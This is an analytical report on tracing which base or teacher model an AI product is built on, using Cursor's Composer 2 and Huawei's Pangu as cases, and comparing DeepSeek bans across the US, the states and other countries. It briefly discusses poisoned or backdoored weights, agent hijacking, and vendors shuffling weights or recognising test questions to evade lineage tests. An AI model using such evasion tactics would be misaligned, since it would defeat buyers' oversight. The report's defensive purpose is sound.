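Customers often have to rely on a vendor to tell them which model its product is built on. On March 19, 2026, the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without naming the Chinese model underneath. According to a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) sent the company that April, Anysphere had described Composer 2 as "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning". The committees wrote that within hours, an independent developer examining Cursor's API traffic found an internal name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and that Anysphere confirmed the link only afterward.

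The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Either way, customers learned about the base model from outsiders. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base when it launched Composer 2.5.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi as an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. A vendor can therefore have the developer's permission to use a model without its own customers knowing about it.

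Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and software adjusts all its weights according to how well it does. Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's share of the computing for Composer 2.5 at 85%.

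These percentages measure effort and are a poor guide to how much of the base model's behavior remains. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing to generate attempted solutions, a step that does not itself change any weights. Cursor also started from about a trillion weights that Moonshot had already trained.

Anysphere later told the House committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin (2026) notes in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that the company has made no decision and set no timetable.

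### What a supplier's records prove

The benefits office's vendor could state in writing that its case-file assistant is "fine-tuned from model X". This would help the office in a later dispute by recording what the vendor claimed and when, but it would not prove the claim. A statement can also be true but too vague to be useful. Anysphere's launch description, for example, was accurate because there was a base model. The office should ask for the base model's exact name and version, and for any models the vendor merged into it or used as teachers.

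An honest vendor can also give the wrong answer if it bought its model from a company that had renamed someone else's.

A model card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model, is somewhat better evidence because outsiders can read it and object. On Hugging Face, the person uploading a model can also name its base model and specify whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. The site uses these entries to list a model's descendants. But uploaders can leave this information out, and Hugging Face does not check every entry.

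The other files in the folder can give clues if the vendor forgets to remove them. A configuration file gives the number and size of the layers, and a tokenizer file lists the pieces into which the model splits text. If both match a known model, the office has a reason to investigate further but not proof, because developers often copy a public design and train their own weights from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and nine of them had no training in common with it. The internal name that exposed Composer 2 was a similar clue, and it worked because nobody had taken the minute needed to change it.

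An AI bill of materials is a list of a product's components in a format that software can read. Smalley notes that the House committees' November 2026 report recommends creating one, along with a standard for recording where models come from. Two formats already exist. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. A vendor can use it to record that a model descends from another or was trained on a particular dataset. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. It has fields for a model card and a "pedigree" that lists a component's ancestors.

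The main advantage of these formats is that an organization can search them. If a researcher published a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, a state government with bills of materials for all its software could find, within minutes, every product that listed the model as an ancestor. Without those records, staff would have to email each vendor and wait for replies.

A bill of materials is still the supplier's own statement. Tools can compile much of one automatically for ordinary software, because programs usually list the libraries they load. A weights file does not list the models it was derived from, so a person has to enter them. The supplier can omit one and still produce a correctly formatted file. Teacher models are especially easy to leave out, since a supplier might list "synthetic case summaries" as a dataset without recording which model wrote them.

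Cryptographic signatures offer much stronger proof, but only that a model's files are exactly the ones the key's holder signed. The publisher's software calculates a checksum for each file in the model's folder and signs the list of checksums with a secret key. Anyone can check the files and signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one weight. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer had helped to develop it.

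Checking for a valid signature from OpenAI's real identity would have protected people from the fake OpenAI page that HiddenLayer found. But a publisher can validly sign a model that it trained on poisoned data or one with a hidden trigger, and a thief with the publisher's key can sign files too.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the base developer's signature no longer matches and the vendor has to sign the result itself. The vendor can add a signed statement that links the checksum of its product to the checksum of the base model. The signature proves who made the claim, but the office still has to trust the claim unless somebody watches or repeats the training.

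The exception is when the vendor ships its changes as a separate adapter. The office can then confirm which base model the product uses, without having to trust the vendor, by checking that the base model's weights file is identical to the one the foreign developer published. This works only if the office receives the files, which it would not if the vendor hosted the assistant.

### Comparing the weights

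When both models' weights are available, a lineage test doesn't require the vendor's records. Zhu and colleagues' method relies on the order of the thousands of internal units in each layer. This order is arbitrary, so swapping the 5th unit with the 900th, together with their connections, doesn't change any of the model's answers. If two developers start from separate random weights, the 5th unit in one model would resemble the 5th unit in the other only by chance. A fine-tuned model, however, keeps the order of its base model.

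The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order. The result is a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would match at least this well by chance. One way to calculate it is to make T copies of the first model with the units shuffled and count the number k that resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does:

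p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If a tester makes 999 shuffled copies and none of them is as close as the original, p is 0.001. A tester who accused a vendor only when p was that low would wrongly flag about one in 1,000 unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues used a faster calculation that can give far smaller p-values without requiring all the copies.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 that the 21 models form. It also worked on Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original training. Composer 2 is a much harder case. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor's training was about 300% of the base model's, which by this rough measure is eight times as heavy as Llemma's.

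A vendor could hide its base model from the first test by shuffling the units before release. The researchers therefore designed a second test, which realigns the units by how they react to the same inputs and also works on models with different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but across 141 unrelated pairs its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For every related pair they tried, the value was close to zero, even after they had retrained entire layers from scratch. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

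Neither test shows which model came first. Two products built on the same third model will also match each other, so an investigator needs release dates or other records as well. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle. For example, outsiders cannot compare Composer's weights with Kimi K2.5's because Cursor offers Composer only through its own products. A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret could let an auditor run the comparison and report only the result.

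### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A model's origin can be disputed even when its weights are public. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, at the end of June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer, then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in the two models. It reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

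Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source projects and said it had followed their licenses. Part of the published code carried a Qwen copyright notice. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused the team of copying, but offered no evidence that outsiders could easily check.

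The strength of the correlation as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score that high. If the spread of weights tends to rise with depth in most models, two models from different companies could correlate strongly without sharing any training. Critics made this objection and reported high correlations between other models with no known connection. HonestAGI's figure was not a p-value, so it had no false-alarm rate attached. The copyright notice was weak evidence too, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without using the model's weights.

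The dispute appears never to have been settled in public. A convincing answer would need a test that its designers had already tried on many pairs of unrelated models and that could compare different designs, since Pangu Pro MoE divides its work among many specialized subnetworks and Qwen2.5-14B does not. The second test that Zhu and colleagues developed comes closer to this. Buyers should ask for a method's false-alarm rate before acting on a match, particularly when the accuser is anonymous and the accused company's rivals would benefit.

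### Testing a product through its answers

The benefits office can usually question the vendor's assistant but not download it. A simple first check is to compare token counts. Many services report how many tokens each request used, so the office can send the assistant odd words, names and foreign phrases, then run the same text through the public tokenizer of the suspected base model. If the counts agree on hundreds of examples, the product probably uses the same tokenizer. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokenizer, but an unrelated model can use it too, so a match alone doesn't show that the product was built on that base.

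Better tests use the answers themselves. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the suspected base model gets wrong, since correct answers are little help when many good models share them. It keeps a question if the base confidently picks the same wrong answer however the choices are ordered and an unrelated model seldom picks that answer. It then puts these questions to the product and counts how many of the base's mistakes the product repeats.

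In one example, the source model was Qwen-2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, a version of it trained to follow instructions matched its answers 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched them 21 times. On 40 questions chosen by the method, the two models matched the source 39 and 10 times. A brand name is a poor guide to lineage, since the researchers classed Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated even though Alibaba made both.

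*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) also compares outputs, checking whether the product agrees with the suspected base more often than unrelated models do. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, compared with Kimi K2.5's trillion.

| Test | What the tester needs | Tested on | Related models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' first test | Both models' weights | 210 pairs | 69 of 69 pairs | Depends on the p-value the tester requires |
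| Stemma | The base's weights and the ability to question the product | 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | The ability to question both models | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |

The last two false-alarm rates are shares of different totals. Stemma wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, while 5% to 10% of the matches that Nikolić and colleagues reported were wrong. The second figure would be higher in a market where few products were built on the suspected base model.

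If the office doesn't know which base to suspect, it may have to test many. With a false-match rate of 1% and independent errors, comparing an unrelated product with 50 possible bases would give about a 39% chance of at least one false match. The office should therefore use other clues to shorten the list first, and treat a match as a reason to question the vendor.

Stemma also held up well when only the deployment settings changed, detecting 93.5% of related pairs across 1,260 comparisons at the same false-alarm rate. Heavy retraining is a more serious problem. The 87.8% figure combines many kinds of changes to the weights, so it cannot be applied to a model retrained as heavily as Composer 2. Such a model might have lost many of its base's characteristic mistakes, and a failure to match would then be weak evidence that the vendor used another base.

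A vendor can also interfere with the test. Zhang and colleagues assume that the vendor does not try to recognize the questions or change its answers to them. Their scoring counts an unusable reply as a mismatch, so an assistant whose system prompt limits it to case files could seem unrelated to its true base because it declines to answer. Either the vendor would need to turn that prompt off for the test, or the office would need to write questions about case files that have a small set of possible answers.

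### Why a teacher is harder to identify

All these tests work best when a product has inherited another model's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model and its teacher as independent if they started from different random weights. Their test would therefore link the second vendor's assistant to its American base but not to its foreign teacher.

Comparing answers could in principle detect a teacher, because the student learned from the teacher's answers. But the vendor trained the student only on summaries of practice files. The student had little chance to learn which exam questions the teacher gets wrong, so a test like Stemma's could easily miss the connection. Using several teachers would leave a weaker trace of each.

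Asking an assistant who made it is not a reliable way to identify the underlying model. The vendor can give the assistant any name in the system prompt, and training data from recent web pages may include thousands of conversations in which another chatbot introduces itself. A model may call itself DeepSeek because it was trained on DeepSeek's outputs, because it picked up the name from web pages, or because it was instructed to.

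The best evidence of distillation is often in the teacher model's logs. The House committees' letter to Anysphere describes a Chinese laboratory that moved half its traffic to a new American model within a day of the model's release. Outsiders would need account records and traffic data to test such an accusation, and the accusing company has commercial reasons to keep those private.

Even those logs don't exist when a vendor downloads an open-weight teacher and runs it on its own computers. The vendor's training files may then be the only direct evidence. The office would have to ask the vendor to keep the prompts, the teacher's exact version and a sample of the outputs, so that an auditor could rerun the teacher and check whether it gives similar answers.

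### Products that keep changing

A lineage test applies to the model that answered on the day of the test. Cursor's page on Composer describes a process that learns from users' interactions and can release an improved version several times a day. These versions may all share one base, but the next major model may have a different one. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so customers of the same product could end up using a model with no Kimi weights.

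Many vendors also use several models at once, so one name on a product's label could not describe the mixture. They might send short case files to a cheap model and long ones to a more capable model, or switch when one is overloaded. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash counted 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs.

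Mixing models also weakens tests based on answers. Suppose the vendor sends 10% of requests to a foreign model that would repeat 39 of a suspected base's 40 characteristic answers, and the rest to an unrelated model that would repeat 10 (the scores in the Qwen example). The assistant would score about 13 on average, barely more than the unrelated model alone. The vendor's software might also send multiple-choice questions to one model and real case files to another, in which case the test would miss the model that handles the case files.

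The office therefore needs the vendor to keep disclosing which models it uses for as long as the office uses the product. A bill of materials from the day of purchase would soon be out of date. The House committees asked Anysphere what it was doing to tell customers which model was processing their data, and which country that model came from, at the time of each request. The benefits office's vendor could attach the model's name, exact version, base model and host to every summary and save them in the log. If staff later found that one model was omitting medical costs, they could recheck the files it had summarized.

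A vendor that updates its model every few hours would send the office too many notices if it announced every version. It could instead record routine updates in the log and give advance notice only when it plans to add a model, change the base model, use a new teacher model or move to another host, since any of these could make the office's earlier tests irrelevant.

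## What current bans and purchasing rules cover

Most current bans name DeepSeek and give its handling of users' data as their main reason, but they differ in what they prohibit. Virginia's order covers applications, an Australian direction covers "products, applications and web services", and a US federal order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Some bans forbid an agency from running DeepSeek's weights even on an isolated server, where DeepSeek would receive no data. One expressly exempts this use, and several are unclear about it.

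### The US order against DeepSeek

On October 20, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes much of the order, which is dated July 24. The order does not apply to national security systems or to the separate systems that agencies use for the most closely guarded intelligence. It also does not restrict private use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). Nor does it bind the benefits office, which belongs to a state.

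Most of the risks that DHS cites come from DeepSeek's own service: Chinese intelligence agencies could access its servers, it collects users' personal information, sensitive government data in prompts could end up in China, and its iPhone app has flaws. These risks don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own isolated server.

Only one quoted sentence concerns the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." "Malware" fits the evidence poorly, since Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official DeepSeek-R1 weights. "Other security vulnerabilities" is easier to defend if it includes agent hijacking, which CAISI measured in local copies of DeepSeek's models ten months before the order. But the sources that Bot Mutiny names from the order's footnotes are DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis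 of the app, none of which is a test of the weights.

The order nevertheless covers the weights wherever they run. Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, those of its affiliates, and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A copy of R1 on an agency's own server is a DeepSeek product, and a domestic cloud company's R1 service almost certainly counts as a third-party service that uses one.

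Whether the ban covers other derivatives depends on what "DeepSeek implementations" means. Bot Mutiny's account, the most detailed in the press, does not define the term, and news organizations have paraphrased it differently. Chan (2026), in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, refers to products developed using DeepSeek, where "DeepSeek" could mean the company, its app or its code. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, refers to products developed using DeepSeek's models.

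In software, an implementation is usually a working version of a design. On a narrow reading, the phrase therefore covers products that run DeepSeek's weights, including fine-tuned versions such as R1 1776, or that send requests to DeepSeek's service. That reading would allow the second vendor's case-file assistant, an American model trained on summaries written by a DeepSeek model, because it contains no DeepSeek weights.

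A broad reading would cover anything that DeepSeek's technology helped to make. That would include the second vendor's assistant, and also an ordinary payroll program with no AI in it if its programmers had used a DeepSeek-based coding tool. It might even include other companies' models. For example, Moonshot trained its own weights for Kimi K2, but the model closely follows the published design of DeepSeek-V3. An agency could not check all its software for links like these, so the narrow reading is more workable, though a cautious official might still follow the broad one.

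The two duties also cover different products. Bot Mutiny says the ban on buying names DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while only the duty to remove names third-party products. Read literally, the rules would let an agency buy a vendor's fine-tuned DeepSeek model and then require the agency to remove it immediately. DHS surely did not intend this, and no sensible purchasing officer would try it, but the rules would have been better drafted with the same list for both duties.

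DeepSeek is the only developer the order names. An agency could replace a DeepSeek model with one from Moonshot or Alibaba without breaking the order, although both companies operate under the same Chinese intelligence law. Johnson (2026) notes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones.

### Exceptions and China's response

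The exception process is the only part of the order in which the form of deployment could clearly matter. An agency can ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for an exception. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other protections it would use. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server could offer the isolation as its protection.

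The deadline may already have passed. Agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order's issuance, but the notice does not specify whether that period began on July 24 or when DHS published the order. The first date would put the deadline at September 22, four weeks before publication, and the second at December 19. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to June 26 instead and describes the 60 days as advance notice that agencies must give, but the text that Bot Mutiny quotes supports neither claim.

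DHS encourages agencies that have not yet removed DeepSeek to monitor traffic, keep better logs, control data exports and flag unusual activity. These steps could detect an app or agent sending files abroad, but not a slanted summary.

China objected on the day of publication. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). Zhang reports in the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harmed China's interests. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment.

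Chinese analysts quoted by Zhang predicted that the ban would raise costs for US agencies and their contractors. This is plausible for an agency that relied on a cheap DeepSeek model, but Johnson notes that some agencies had already been blocking such models at their own discretion, and that the Commerce Department confirmed in 2025 that it had blocked them.

The analysts' claim that the order would do little to limit wider use is better supported. Zhang cites CNBC figures for OpenRouter, the service that passes prompts to many hosts. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of the tokens US companies used there every week since February 8, 2026, and their share had reached 46%. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but the figures show that many potential federal suppliers might have to check their products.

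### What federal contractors must do

DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to a 2017 DHS directive that barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The act created an interagency council that investigates suppliers and recommends whether to exclude them.

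Three officials can act on a recommendation: the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The director of national intelligence issued the first public order under the act in September 2025. It excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, so the law is not limited to suppliers from hostile countries.

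An order also affects companies that sell to the government. A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids contractors to supply an excluded company's products or use them in performing the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least once every three months. A contractor that discovers an excluded product in its work has three business days to report it. Contractors must pass the same duties on to their subcontractors.

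Agencies are moving these rules as part of a rewrite of the purchasing regulations. DHS has put the prohibition in a new section, FAR 40.202(e), so a newer contract may cite a different number for much the same duty.

The clause requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for information they already have about excluded products, without having to conduct an audit. This works well enough for Acronis, because a company normally knows which backup software it has licensed, but badly for models, because a vendor can buy a renamed DeepSeek derivative without knowing it. That vendor could make an honest inquiry, find nothing and sell the product to a federal agency. The clause doesn't require a lineage test, which might show that the model was derived from DeepSeek.

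The meaning of "use" is also unsettled. In an analysis of the Acronis order, National Law Review complains that contractors are "left to speculate" about which uses count. If a programmer at a federal contractor uses a coding assistant built on DeepSeek to write part of an agency's website, the contractor appears to have used a prohibited product in its work for the agency, even though it delivers only ordinary code. The clause should not apply if the assistant writes code only for the contractor's own holiday calendar.

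A vendor that sold its assistant to both the benefits office and a federal agency could keep a DeepSeek-based version for the state. But maintaining two versions costs money, and a mix-up could breach a federal contract. Some vendors would probably drop DeepSeek for all their customers, so the order would also affect buyers it does not bind.

### The defense act and two bills

DHS's order does not cover national security systems, but Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in some of them. The annual defense authorization act, passed in December 2025, targeted DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny cites. Another provision requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, and restricts contractors' use of such AI in Pentagon work.

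The Pentagon provision applies based on who developed the AI, so it covers DeepSeek's weights on any server. Whether it covers a model that an American vendor made by fine-tuning those weights is less clear, because DeepSeek developed most of the model but the vendor developed the final product. A model distilled from DeepSeek's onto an American base has an even weaker connection to DeepSeek.

A narrower Senate bill, S. 765, would apply to all executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, its definition covers the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service" that High Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing them. DeepSeek's app and online service clearly fit this definition. Weights running in another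 company's software probably do not, since a file of numbers is neither an application nor a service. The bill's scope therefore matches fairly closely its sponsors' concern about data reaching the Chinese government.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would replace single-company bans with a list. The council that reviews federal suppliers would identify AI developed by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the government would publish the list and update it regularly. Agencies could not buy or use listed AI without an exception, such as one for research or testing. A company could get its product removed from the list by showing that it had no such ties.

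A list would cover Moonshot and Alibaba as easily as DeepSeek, and agencies could look up a name instead of interpreting a phrase. But it would contain only the products officials had found. An American vendor could give a fine-tuned Qwen model a new name, and an agency searching for that name would find nothing unless someone had traced the model back to Qwen. New versions cause a similar problem if the list names models instead of companies. Zhang notes that DeepSeek released the updated model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 days before DHS published its order.

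Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. In November, the House committees were still recommending that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would have been less necessary if the No Adversarial AI Act had been in force.

### State rules

State rules matter more to the benefits office, and their wording varies. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, signed on February 11, 2025, bars state employees and contractors from using "the DeepSeek AI application or any other application developed by DeepSeek" on equipment the state owns or leases. It also bars anyone from using these applications on the state's wireless networks. Employees had until February 12 to delete them.

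Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* gives three reasons for the order: possible access to users' data by the Chinese government, unencrypted transmission, and the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks and harmful prompts. The first two concern the app and the service, while the third is largely a behavior embedded in the model.

If the benefits office were in Virginia, it could probably still run DeepSeek's weights on its own server, because caseworkers would be using a program made by a vendor or the office's own staff, not an application developed by DeepSeek. Allowing this fits the concern about data, since the case files would stay in the building, but it does nothing about jailbreaks.

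The order has a more serious gap when a vendor forwards case files to DeepSeek's online service. Caseworkers would again be using the vendor's application, and the vendor's servers are not state equipment. A lawyer could argue that the office was indirectly using DeepSeek's application, but the text is unclear on this. The files would reach China, which is the harm the governor most wanted to prevent. Only a contract or a separate data rule would clearly forbid the vendor from forwarding them.

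New York's ban, announced the day before Virginia's, also focuses on the app. Employees may not download it to government devices or networks that the state's technology office manages. Both bans are easy to enforce because technicians can search devices for the app and block its addresses.

Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed broader wording. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bills against the use of DeepSeek "and other Chinese AI models" on state-issued devices. Kansas later enacted its bill. A rule about models covers downloaded weights more naturally than a rule about applications, and including other Chinese models prevents an office from switching from DeepSeek to Qwen. But both bills tied the ban to state devices, so officials would have to decide whether it covers a caseworker who uses a state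 laptop to open a vendor's website while the Chinese model runs on the vendor's server.

If a vendor sold the same assistant to three states, one might therefore ask whether it was a DeepSeek application, another whether anyone had downloaded it, and the third whether a Chinese model was running on a state laptop. An office using the assistant could not learn from the answers who received its case files.

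### Rules in other countries

On February 4, 2025, Australia directed government bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from their systems and mobile devices, and to prevent staff from using or installing them. The main concerns were that DeepSeek collects data and that a foreign government could demand it. "Web services" clearly covers DeepSeek's website and API. "Products" could include downloaded weights, since DeepSeek produced them, but the stated risk would not apply to weights on an isolated government server. A cautious agency would ask for guidance before installing the weights.

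A few days earlier, on January 31, 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. The ministry described the service as a Chinese product that could send data across borders and leak information. The instruction is simple enough for any employee to follow, but the explanation concerns an online service, so it leaves open whether a public laboratory could study the weights offline. Taiwan also has stronger reasons than most governments to avoid the weights, given how Qwen models answered Ko's questions about Taiwan's political status.

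In July 2025, the Czech Republic's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned about DeepSeek's products because of weak data protection, the amount of information the company collects, and its duties under Chinese law. The warning covers apps, websites, web services and programming interfaces, but explicitly exempts DeepSeek's open-source models when an organization runs them locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

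A warning under Czech law is weaker than a ban. It requires organizations covered by the cybersecurity act to take the threat into account when they assess risks and choose protections. The government separately barred the state administration from using DeepSeek's products.

The Czech exemption matches the data concerns in the warning. It allows a university or hospital to use the model under a stated condition. But a self-hosted R1-0528 with access to a hospital's email would meet that condition and could still be hijacked. The hospital would have to deal with that under its general duty to manage risks.

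It is also unclear whether "locally" includes a Czech cloud company running the weights for a customer. The company would have no contact with DeepSeek, but the customer itself would not be running the model. This arrangement is likely to become common because few hospitals can afford the hardware for a large model.

### The rules compared

The table gives the most natural reading of each rule for a model made by DeepSeek. "Fine-tuned" and "distilled" refer to another company's product, and "unclear" means a reasonable official could decide either way.

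| Rule | Main risk cited | Developer-hosted | Third-party-hosted | Self-hosted | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | Data reaching China, flaws in the app, possible malware or flaws in the models | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Defense act, Pentagon provision | None given | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| S. 765 (bill) | Data reaching the Chinese government | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
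| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Ties to a foreign adversary | Covered once listed | Covered once listed | Covered once listed | Unclear unless listed by name | Unclear unless listed by name |
| Virginia order | Data reaching China, unencrypted traffic, jailbreaks | Covered on state equipment and networks | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
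| Kansas law | Ties to a country of concern | Covered on state devices | Unclear | Covered on state devices | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australian direction | Data collection and foreign government access | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Taiwanese ban | Data crossing borders and leaking | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Czech warning | Weak data protection and Chinese law | Covered | Unclear | Exempt if it has no contact with DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |

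All the rules are easiest to apply to DeepSeek's own service, where the evidence about data is also strongest. Their coverage differs once someone else runs or changes the weights. The DHS order covers much more than the main risk it cites, while Virginia's order can fail to cover that risk when a vendor forwards files. None of the rules requires a test for hijacking or slanted answers before an agency uses a model, or limits what an agent may do with the agency's records.

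### The House committees' report

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy", but that much of the use is hard to track. They attributed the demand to price, customization and performance close to that of the best models. They also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and performance.

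The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and consulted AI developers, security executives, researchers and federal agencies. The three companies' records are good evidence of why large technology firms choose these models, but not of what share of American businesses do so, because three companies that attracted an investigation are not a representative sample. Any national estimate is also uncertain because the models are hard to track.

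The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove because their derivatives are harder to trace, and replacing them "can take months of work".

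This comparison is persuasive about cost and delay. Anysphere launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, which shows how quickly a model's origin can become hard to see. The comparison is weaker on control, because a telecom supplier that maintains its equipment can keep changing it after installation, while the developer of downloaded weights cannot change them. A company that discovers a Chinese base model in its product therefore usually has more time to replace it safely.

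The committees also worry about dependence. They note that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Chan reports that Beijing proposed export restrictions on some advanced models in October 2026. Buyers that already have the weights could keep running them but might not get later versions or repairs.

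The recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative; knowing which models are running, which includes the AI bill of materials; sharing information about threats; penalizing companies that illicitly extract American models' outputs; and setting lasting rules with allies. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's article on the report. This would go further than DHS's order, which names one company, but the recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

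If the government required suppliers to record their base models and teacher models before it adopted a ban, contractors could search those records when the ban took effect. If the ban came first, many contractors would have only their suppliers' assurances to rely on.

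## How to write rules that follow the risk

A buyer can check a product against a list of developers in minutes, and the list gives some protection against dangers that tests miss. But the list works only if the buyer knows who trained the model inside the product. A rule based on deployment and lineage instead sets conditions on who receives the data, which files run, whose weights they contain and what the system may do. A government can combine the two by using developer lists for hosted services and a few critical systems, and conditions for other downloaded and derivative models.

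### The case for naming developers

A buyer can test a model for months without finding a hidden trigger, so there is good reason to judge a model partly by its maker. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that the most serious risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that produces it. A clean test result would not change the conditions Remler describes, in which Chinese companies have neither the legal basis nor the political room to refuse the Communist Party, and Chinese rules give the authorities access to developers' training data and weights.

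The US government has already banned one company's software on similar grounds. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article also by Remler, describes the Commerce Department's June 2024 ban on products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Russian law compelled companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and Kaspersky's software had privileged access to users' computers. The department found that risk unacceptable however well the software worked. An AI agent that can read an agency's records and send its email has similarly deep access.

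The strength of this argument depends on what a failure would cost. Let S be the yearly saving from choosing the foreign model, L the loss if the model caused serious harm, and d the extra yearly probability of that harm compared with the next-best model. On cost alone, the buyer should avoid the foreign model when:

d × L > S

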